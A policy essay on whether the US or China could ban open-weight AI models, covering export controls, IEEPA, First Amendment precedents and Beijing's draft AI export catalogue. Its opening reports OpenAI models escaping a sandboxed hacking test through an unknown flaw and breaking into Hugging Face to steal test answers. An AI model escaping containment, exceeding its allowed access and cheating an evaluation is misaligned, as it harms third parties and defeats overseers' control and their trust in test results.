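In July 2026, closed OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, and an open-weight model helped with the defence. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it had not released. To find the limits of what they could do, it had made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters that protect its public service. The models escaped from their isolated test network through a previously unknown software flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers, according to *GPT Goes Out of Control in Internal Test and Breaks Into Hugging Face* (Yang, 2026).

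Hugging Face knew none of this when it found the intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes many thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. Its staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened.

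Hugging Face's team first tried leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, inside the company. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), chief executive Clem Delangue added that a company cannot risk a provider flagging its account in the middle of an attack. Delangue's business depends on open models and he has long opposed restricting them, but the blocked requests are still a concrete problem.

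David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, took the incident as proof that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle freely. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Hugging Face's reading is better, because dropping the safeguards for everyone would also help attackers. Providers could instead relax them for vetted defenders, much as Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies, although the defenders would still have to send sensitive data to an outside firm.

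A ban on open-weight models would not have prevented this attack, because the attacking models were closed and one was unreleased. OpenAI's public service, with its filters on, might well have refused the same work. The techniques were familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* identifies the operator's speed and autonomy as the new elements, so skilled people with ordinary tools could probably have done something similar more slowly. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, argues that the episode does not fit a division between open and closed models, or between American and Chinese ones.

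A ban could have made the defence harder, depending on its type and timing. Zhipu had published GLM-5.2 only a month earlier. If China had already banned such releases, Hugging Face would have needed an older or weaker open-weight model. Such a model might have been good enough, since sorting through a log is easier than writing exploits. An American ban on use by private companies would have ruled out GLM-5.2, but the proposals before Congress would not restrict private companies' use.

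Rules that separate South Korean banks' internal networks from outside ones restrict the banks' use of external AI services. Lee reports that regulators are considering relaxing the rules so that banks can use more AI in defence. In principle, banks could run a downloaded model inside the separated network, without an outside connection.

### Why incident counts are biased

Many publicly known cases of misuse involve closed models, but few clearly involve downloaded ones. This is partly because OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own logs for suspicious activity and publish what they find, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have no logs from people who run the weights privately. Victims can also seldom tell from an intrusion which model the attacker used.

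Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight one. Days later, OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. If a criminal had been running a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, no developer could have come forward, and the model might have remained unknown. In South Korea, investigators found traces of ARTEX on a server, but the models came to light only because the attacker had carelessly left folders open.

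Finding private use can take months. Genians tracked servers belonging to Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's main intelligence agency, and found three programs for running AI models locally. One had left keys that it creates on first launch, which showed that someone had run it, not just downloaded it. Another had a database for connecting a model to the user's own documents, which could include stolen ones. Genians concluded that the group was still learning, and did not find that it had trained its own models. It also noted that running models locally appeals to state hackers because their conversations never reach an outside company.

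The bias is smaller for open-weight models used through a hosting company, because users leave records there, as the South Korean attacker may have done with the reseller. Developers of closed models decide which cases to make public, so misuse of those models is also undercounted, though probably by less. Even so, the few confirmed attacks with downloaded models are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, and they cannot be used to estimate how many went unnoticed.

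Defensive use is just as hard to count. Hugging Face chose to explain how it used GLM-5.2, but a company that analyses an intrusion on its own servers has little reason to publish anything about it.

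## What the United States could legally ban

No American statute restricts the publication of model weights. An administration that wanted to act quickly would have to use laws that Congress passed for other purposes, such as controlling exports or responding to threats from abroad. Those laws give it considerable power over Americans' use of Chinese models, but much less over what American developers publish.

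### Export rules and published technology

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports. Cremean (2026), in a law review article on AI, says these controls can cover technology and information, which would seem to include model weights. However, the department's regulations exclude technology and software that the owner has published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Google might need a licence to send the unpublished weights of a Gemini model to a customer in Shanghai, but it doesn't need one to post a Gemma model on Hugging Face, where the same customer can download it.

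The Biden administration kept this exclusion in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to the list of controlled technologies, under entry 4E091. As *The Open Weight Paradox* points out, the exclusion for published weights left most open-source development outside the rule. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, since there was little point in restricting capabilities that were already freely available. If the rule had lasted, a strong Chinese release could therefore have loosened the controls on American closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

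Commerce could narrow the exclusion without Congress because the exclusion is in its own regulations, and it has done so before. In the 1990s it required a licence to post encryption code online. Since 2020 it has controlled some design files for 3D-printed guns even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a machine. A similar exception for models with strong hacking abilities would amount to a ban on releasing them. An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, opposes export controls on open-source models because they would probably be "porous and ineffective" and could reduce American influence.

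The department can act quickly against a closed model. Khawam recounts that in June 2026 the department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models. Such an order would do less to restrain a developer that wants to publish its weights, because the rules, as currently worded, stop covering weights once they are public.

### Rules on foreign technology

Putting a company on the Entity List does not stop Americans from downloading its models. Zhipu is on the list, and Americans can still download its models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it a "puzzling idea" to use export controls against imports. Listing a Chinese developer could still slow it by making American chips harder to get, and cautious American companies might avoid its models.

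Commerce has a more suitable power under its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) programme. The department can prohibit transactions in technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if the technology poses an unacceptable security risk. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author once led AI diplomacy at the State Department, Commerce could use this power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs.

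The essay gives two precedents. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force the company to help Russian intelligence and its software had privileged access to customers' computers. In January 2025 the department banned a category of products, certain technology for internet-connected cars, from any supplier subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A rule on AI could therefore ban only Moonshot's models, or every Chinese model above some measured level of risk.

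The comparison with Kaspersky is imperfect because antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker, whereas a company can run a downloaded model without any contact with China. Commerce would have to find that the weights themselves are dangerous, and there is some evidence for that. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a CrowdStrike finding that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The paper still argues that a hasty ban would fail, because it could not recall downloaded weights and would look arbitrary without published test results.

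ICTS also has a legal weakness. President Trump created the programme by executive order in 2019 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that in July 2026 officials floated using IEEPA directly against Chinese models. But an exception in the Act bars the president from using it to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The Act's examples include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs.

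In 2020 two federal district courts relied partly on this exception to block the first Trump administration's attempt to use IEEPA to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, because people use the app to share informational materials. A developer of Chinese models could argue that a public file of numbers is literally information. The government could reply that Congress wanted to protect books and films, and that a model is more like a machine. A rule against commercial hosting would be easier to defend than a rule against downloading, because it would target a paid service rather than the file itself.

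Treasury sanctions, another IEEPA power, might restrict hosting indirectly. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, a large American host could not lawfully sign that agreement. Companies below the threshold, and people who ignore licences, would be less affected.

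*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that American developers take complaints about stolen technology to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing imports. This seems unlikely to work for downloads, because a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical articles but not data sent electronically.

### What the government buys

The federal government has the most freedom to ban AI models from its own systems. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In April 2025, a House report had recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal agencies, according to CyberScoop. But Reuters found in September 2026 that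 a government website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations.

Kaspersky is again the precedent. In 2017, DHS ordered federal agencies to remove its products, and Congress passed a law banning agencies from using them. A federal appeals court upheld the law in 2018.

Federal purchasing rules can also affect private companies. A 2018 law stops agencies from contracting with companies that rely on Huawei equipment, even if the equipment is unrelated to the contract. CNBC, quoted on Slashdot, reported that a procurement ban on Chinese models could also cover government contractors. If Congress copied the Huawei law, a software firm with one small federal contract might have to stop using Qwen anywhere in its business.

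The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many agencies, has drafted a contract clause on AI that could affect American models too. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that the clause might exclude open-source AI.

### Whether weights are speech

A release ban would face an objection under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest cases come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to put encryption software on the internet.

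When Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, asked to publish an encryption program he had written, the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in his favour. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the full court could decide. The appeals ruling therefore has no binding force, although advocates often cite Bernstein as having settled that code is speech.

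Junger v. Daley is a firmer precedent, though the plaintiff won less. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people cannot. They sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules, and said that judges should consider what code does as well as what it expresses. The decision binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

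Supporters of a release ban can argue that weights are far more functional than source code. A programmer can learn how software works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn how a model works by reading hundreds of billions of numbers, and most people who download GLM-5.3 want to run it. In this respect weights resemble compiled software, which the Bernstein panel expressly left out of its ruling.

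Opponents of a ban can answer that researchers do study weights, and that publishing them lets other scientists check and extend the work. Junger's comparison of source code to a musical score also helps their case, because the score is protected even though few people can read the notation.

The functional argument is a better reason to give weights less protection than to give them none. The Second Circuit, another appeals court, took this approach in 2001 to a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

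If courts treated weights the same way, the government would have to show that a ban served an important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, directly reduced a real harm, and restricted no more speech than necessary. Preventing cyberattacks is plainly an important aim, but it would be harder to show that a ban reduced them, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Attackers can already download GLM-5.3, so stopping Nvidia from publishing a weaker model would do little to reduce hacking. The government would have a stronger case if an American developer were about to publish a model well ahead of any now in circulation.

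The Bernstein panel also objected that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no court review. The Export Control Reform Act still exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a release ban based on that act would invite the same objection.

A ban based on what Chinese models say about Tiananmen Square would be much harder to defend than one based on the risk of hacking. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends that the government measure models' "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary" as well as their security flaws.

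No court has decided whether weights are speech, or whether they count as informational materials under IEEPA. No court has ruled on a licence requirement for publishing them, either.

### The debate of July and August 2026

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July made the debate public. Independent rankings placed the model between first and third in the world (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Granados Hernández and Hoerr, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, report that it cost about half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On 20 July Axios reported that officials were weighing ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*).

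Later that week Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation and said the company had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions and Entity List designations, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). Bessent wrote that "open source is not open season on American IP". Moonshot denied distilling other models. Nathan Lambert argued that Anthropic's Fable 5, the model Moonshot had supposedly copied, came out too late to have made much difference. Uren thought the administration "seems certain" to list some Chinese companies over this, but it had not done so by mid-October.

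The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies eventually signed, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power.

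The letter does not mention China, which helps explain how so many competitors could sign it, because a company could support American open-weight models and still want Chinese ones kept out. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, has called for official guidance that would make it riskier for companies to use Chinese open-weight models, according to CEPA.

In a separate letter about Chinese models, start-ups asked for continued access to "open models already available worldwide, with proportionate safeguards". *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports 179 signatories, and CEPA reports nearly 200. Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" under a ban. That is an interested party's guess, and a company that had already downloaded a model could probably keep using it unless the ban covered use.

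Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. In its reply, it opposed a "blanket ban on open-weights models" but called for measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states, and for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that developers of open-weight models cannot revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse after release. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that the distillation policy would remove Anthropic's cheapest competitors on the basis of unproven allegations. The testing proposal less clearly serves Anthropic's commercial interest, because it would also apply to Claude.

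Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, as planned. By early August the administration had settled on a voluntary review, in which developers give the government access to frontier models 30 days before release. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The White House had no plans to publish the framework.

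Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the industry that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk. That criticism is sound, because a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model after launch if a problem emerges, so a check before release matters more for an open one. For now the exemption has a limited effect, because American open models are not the best at hacking.

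### Proposals in the autumn

A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models to compete with Chinese ones and publicise the risks of the Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Two other pending bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, concern chip exports.

The administration also considered a milder measure than a ban. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Airbnb said it runs mostly American models and uses its few Chinese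 ones only through approved American providers.

On 20 November the two House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their joint report with 12 recommendations. They released it hours after President Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The report's prohibitions are the narrow bans described earlier on use in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

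Many of the chairmen's other recommendations would encourage American open-weight models. The chairmen want developers of these models to have access to federal computing resources, and agencies to use their products. Smalley reports that they also recommend systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Without such a list, a ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would be hard to apply to a product like Cursor's, whose Chinese base model was not publicly known at first.

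The chairmen cite Huawei to justify early action. A House committee warned about the company's equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that models would be harder to remove, because people can adapt and rename them. This is a good argument for keeping Chinese models out of a power grid's control systems, but it has little bearing on cyber misuse, because an attacker can use a model the victim has not installed.

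The committee's report does not amount to a ban on open-weight models, and its recommendations have no legal force. The administration could adopt most of the purchasing rules without Congress. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

### Which bans are available

Congress could give the government powers it now lacks. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Court relied mainly on China's ability to collect data about American users. A model running on an American server does not have to send any data to China, so Congress would have to justify a ban on Chinese models on other grounds, such as the risk of hidden flaws in the code they write.

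A statute would be most useful for a conditional rule. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says the National Institute of Standards and Technology can already write testing guidelines but cannot make them binding. Its companion essay proposes that every capable model, whatever its origin, should have to pass a safety test before entering the American market. Congress could set a clear threshold for hacking ability, a short deadline for the regulator and a right of appeal to a court, which would answer the Bernstein panel's main complaints. Developers could still object that the threshold was arbitrary, or that no open-weight model could ever pass the test.

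The table gives a judgement on each measure as the law stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Can the administration act alone? | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Use ban on federal agencies and their contractors | Yes, for most purchasing rules | Good |
| Use ban on private companies | Probably, for hosting and selling; doubtful for downloading | Uncertain for hosting; poor for downloading |
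| Export control on unpublished weights | Yes | Fairly good |
| Release ban, including an export control on publication | Only by narrowing the exclusion for published technology | Poor while stronger Chinese models are freely available |
| Conditional rule on publication | Only as a voluntary scheme; a secure binding rule needs Congress | Better than a release ban, if the terms are precise |

The measures easiest to defend in court would do the least to limit hacking. Removing DeepSeek from federal computers may protect the government's data, but a criminal can still download the model.

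## What China could ban, and what its government has signalled

A Chinese release ban would stop more of the strongest open-weight models than an American one, and Beijing could impose it more easily. Chinese ministries can restrict the export of a technology without asking the legislature, and companies have little hope of stopping them in court. Whether the government wants a ban is less clear. In June and early July 2026, officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models, but on 17 July President Xi Jinping called for more open source.

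### Export controls

China's main tool is its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, which the October draft would extend to 23 AI technologies. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. The commerce and science ministries draw up the catalogue under the Foreign Trade Law and have revised it several times since 2001. In August 2020, while ByteDance was negotiating a forced sale of TikTok's American business, the ministries added recommendation algorithms to the restricted list. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell the algorithm that made TikTok valuable.

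This method works on weights only if publishing them counts as an export, and the Chinese draft treats it as one. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the technology exports that would get an automatic licence. Once the draft is final, Beijing could stop a release by deciding that the model no longer qualifies for that licence. US rules exclude published technology, so US officials would have to narrow that exclusion before they could do the same.

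The Export Control Law of 2020 is a separate route. It covers dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, which has a separate list, the Ministry of Commerce's *Licensing Catalogue for Dual-Use Items and Technologies* (2025). The law also allows temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted items. Chinese developers often announce a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3 and Zhipu about two weeks with GLM-5.3, which would have given officials time to impose a temporary control.

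The ministry can also aim controls under this law at one country. On 5 August 2026 it tightened controls on exports of drone-related items to the United States, according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre (2026). That approach would not work for open weights, because anyone abroad could download the files and pass them on to an American. To keep the weights from Americans, the ministry would have to stop publication altogether.

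An exporter that acts without a licence and earns nothing from it faces a fine of 500,000 to 5 million yuan, roughly $70,000 to $700,000. That is small for a company the size of Alibaba, but officials can also suspend a company's business in serious cases, and prosecutors can bring charges.

### Registration of AI services and direct pressure

Since August 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China. These rules do not apply to organisations that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so publishing weights does not in itself require registration. The regulator's checks concentrate on illegal and politically sensitive content and barely cover hacking.

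Registration could still give the regulator leverage, because Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all run services in China as well as publishing weights. The regulator could hold up approval of a new chatbot until the company agreed not to publish the weights of the model behind it, though no such case is publicly known.

Beijing has put pressure on an AI company that had already left the country. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks, according to *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026). In April 2026 the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the deal undone, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.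 An open-weight developer that moved abroad to escape a release ban would probably face similar treatment, at least while its founders or engineers had ties to China.

### Why a ban would be easier to impose in China

An American release ban would face a First Amendment challenge, and the government would have to show a court that the ban reduced a real harm. China's constitution also promises freedom of speech, but Chinese courts do not strike down national rules for violating it. If the Commerce Ministry refuses a licence under the Export Control Law, the company can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final.

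The ministries can also act before consultation ends, as they did in October when they made registration compulsory immediately. US officials can act just as fast against a closed model, as they did with Anthropic in June, but not against a developer that wants to publish its model's weights.

Chinese companies still have some influence over the rules. Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm in Beijing, who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the AI entries after the first draft and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. Yuyuan Tantian has ties to the state broadcaster and was defending the policy, so it had reason to stress how well officials had listened. But the published draft does favour the companies, because it does not restrict most of their business abroad.

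### The meetings of June and July

According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, the Commerce Ministry had led meetings over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and officials from the state planning agency. Reuters relied on three people who knew about the talks and were not authorised to discuss them.

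Two of the sources said the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. One said officials also talked about making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. According to two of the sources, the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would come into force.

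Two of the sources also said Chinese officials feared that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said publicly that China needs its own Mythos. China could build one without publishing it, so this fear is not an obvious reason to favour open release.

Reuters could not learn how the restrictions would work, but pointed to a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The experts proposed that developers of basic open-source tools only have to file a notice, that more advanced technology go through a security review, and that the most sensitive frontier models be barred from public release or kept for use within China. The experts were not speaking for the government, and publication in a court journal shows only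 that such a proposal is acceptable to discuss.

Three sources are good evidence that the meetings took place, but weaker evidence of what the government wanted. Officials may raise an idea to see how companies react, and an employee who dislikes the idea has a reason to tell a reporter about it. Neither the ministry nor the companies answered Reuters' questions.

### What Beijing has decided since

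The draft of 16 October is the closest the government has come to a decision. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began preparing it in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies beforehand, so the meetings Reuters described were probably part of that work. If so, the open-source side did fairly well, because although the draft restricts the most advanced models, it exempts weights that are already public and gives new open releases an automatic licence. The Ministry of Commerce's announcement contains no new offence of stealing AI technology and no limits on who may fund start-ups.

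A large model would count as restricted if it met any one of several tests. One is training with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure the Biden administration used in its abandoned framework. Another is having at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). A third is ranking in the global top ten for performance, use or efficiency, although the draft does not specify which rankings count, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

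By Rong's count, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are above the size limit. DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. The exemption for public technology covers the published versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, so the draft is stricter with companies that keep their weights private than with those that have published them.

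The draft would apply separate tests, based on training data, to models of any size. It would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", the state's most sensitive category, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

The draft's entries on hacking are the most relevant to a release ban. They would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said that malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger national security if non-state groups obtained it. American advocates of restrictions give much the same reason. However, EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export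 Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) points out that anyone could already download GLM-5.3 when the ministries published their draft.

The ministry has not made clear publicly whether a general-purpose model that writes exploits counts as malicious-code technology. If the entry covers only specialised tools, Zhipu could publish GLM-5.3's successor with an automatic licence. If it also covers general-purpose models with strong hacking abilities, Zhipu probably could not publish the successor, because companies can get licences for restricted technology but not for prohibited technology. Officials could therefore ban the release of the models most useful to attackers by choosing the broader reading, without announcing a change of policy.

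Registration already gives the ministry some warning of new releases. Exporters must report who will receive the technology, where it will go, what it is for and roughly what it is worth. These reporting requirements suit a sale to one foreign company better than a free download. Exporters must also judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

Reports about DeepSeek and MiniMax leave some doubt about whether registration amounts to permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* reports that the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which sounds like approval. But in the original Chinese, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that they had registered and then completed their open-sourcing and overseas licensing. The announcement likewise requires companies to register but does not mention a decision by the ministry. Neither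 company had commented when Reuters asked.

Researchers at major laboratories have also asked whether the draft covers training or running models on foreign-owned servers abroad, according to EconoTimes. The ministries had not announced a final catalogue by early December.

### Official support for open source, and official warnings

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) disagrees with some observers who took this as proof that China would keep publishing its best models. Xi next spoke about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase "open source and openness" also goes back to a 2017 national AI plan,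 written before large language models existed, so it means more than publishing weights.

Webster concludes that the government supports open models, gives equal weight to security, and has not decided how to balance the two. Official statements since then fit that reading. In October, when Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, the Commerce Ministry replied that China places "equal emphasis on development and security", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). China's 2023 rules on generative AI contain nearly the same phrase. The phrase is compatible with publishing every model or none, so it is little help in predicting what officials will do next.

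The State Council, China's cabinet, has been more specific in its support. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for open-source projects with international influence and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open source. A sudden general ban would contradict that plan, but a ban on a few frontier models would not necessarily do so, because companies could still publish smaller models, tools and data.

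The warnings became stronger in November 2026. The news site ifeng reported that the state planning agency had promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

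Neither text announces a restriction on open weights. If Beijing took the Qiushi essay literally, it would have good reason to stop the release of models that could not be recalled, but it might instead settle for testing before release. Official documents are reliable evidence of what Beijing will defend in public and, once final, of what companies must do, but they reveal little about its private priorities, partly because different ministries can cite different lines of the same speech.

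The releases the government has allowed are another guide to its position. Webster argues that it could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, by legal or other means, so officials must not have seen those releases as an unacceptable risk. He wrote this in mid-August, when the best open-weight models still lagged badly at writing exploits. Two weeks later Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which wrote exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and the government did not stop that either. This suggests considerable tolerance, although officials may not have tested the model in time. The malicious-code entry appeared about seven weeks after GLM-5.3 was released.

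### Reasons to stay open and reasons to close

Open release has won Chinese companies foreign users they could hardly have reached otherwise. Webster adds that it attracts investors and talent, and may bring business to Chinese cloud providers. It also helps companies cope with the shortage of advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve users while training the next model. When a Danish hospital downloads Qwen, the hospital supplies the computers. Alibaba would need far more chips in its own data centres to run a closed service, so closing models would become more attractive if the shortage eased.

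The government gains as well, because foreign developers who build on Chinese models may think better of China, and cheap open models put pressure on American companies' prices. Yuyuan Tantian also argues that open weights help safety, because testing a frontier model takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train one. Many more countries and companies can do the testing if the weights are public.

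Some American analysts see a deliberate plan to make other countries dependent. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment and describes companies giving away the weights, selling products around them, and profiting from the resulting dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee reaches a similar conclusion, citing researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

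The quotation shows that some Chinese researchers think in these terms, but the State Council's aim of international influence is much vaguer. The companies also had commercial reasons to publish, and DeepSeek's breakthrough came seven months before the AI Plus plan, so officials may well have adopted a strategy that was already working. The Huawei comparison is weaker for weights than for equipment, because a customer can keep running a downloaded model without its maker's help. Any dependence would come from needing the next version or from using a Chinese company's cloud.

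Both Chinese companies and the government have reasons to stop publishing model weights. A company that publishes its weights lets other hosts sell the same model, often to the same customers, and reveals much of the model's design to competitors. The government gives up control over a technology that it increasingly treats as a national asset. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the October draft reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad, according to EconoTimes. That preference would favour closed services in the long run, despite the draft's generous treatment of open source.

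Domestic security concerns could also lead Beijing to restrict open models. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger than dissidents using the models to organise. He doubts the latter, a common theory, because Chinese platforms verify users' identities and monitor what they post, and the best models need hardware that can cost millions of dollars. A criminal can use GLM-5.3 against a Chinese bank as easily as against a South Korean one, and a serious attack in China would probably change officials' minds faster than any test score.

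### Companies that are closing on their own

Chinese developers have already begun to keep some of their models closed. Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in 2025 but not those of ERNIE 5.0. Alibaba and ByteDance each offer both open and closed models. The House Homeland Security Committee treats licences like Kimi K3's, which require large hosts to sign a separate agreement, as the start of a "monetization phase" in which companies begin to charge the users they attracted with free models.

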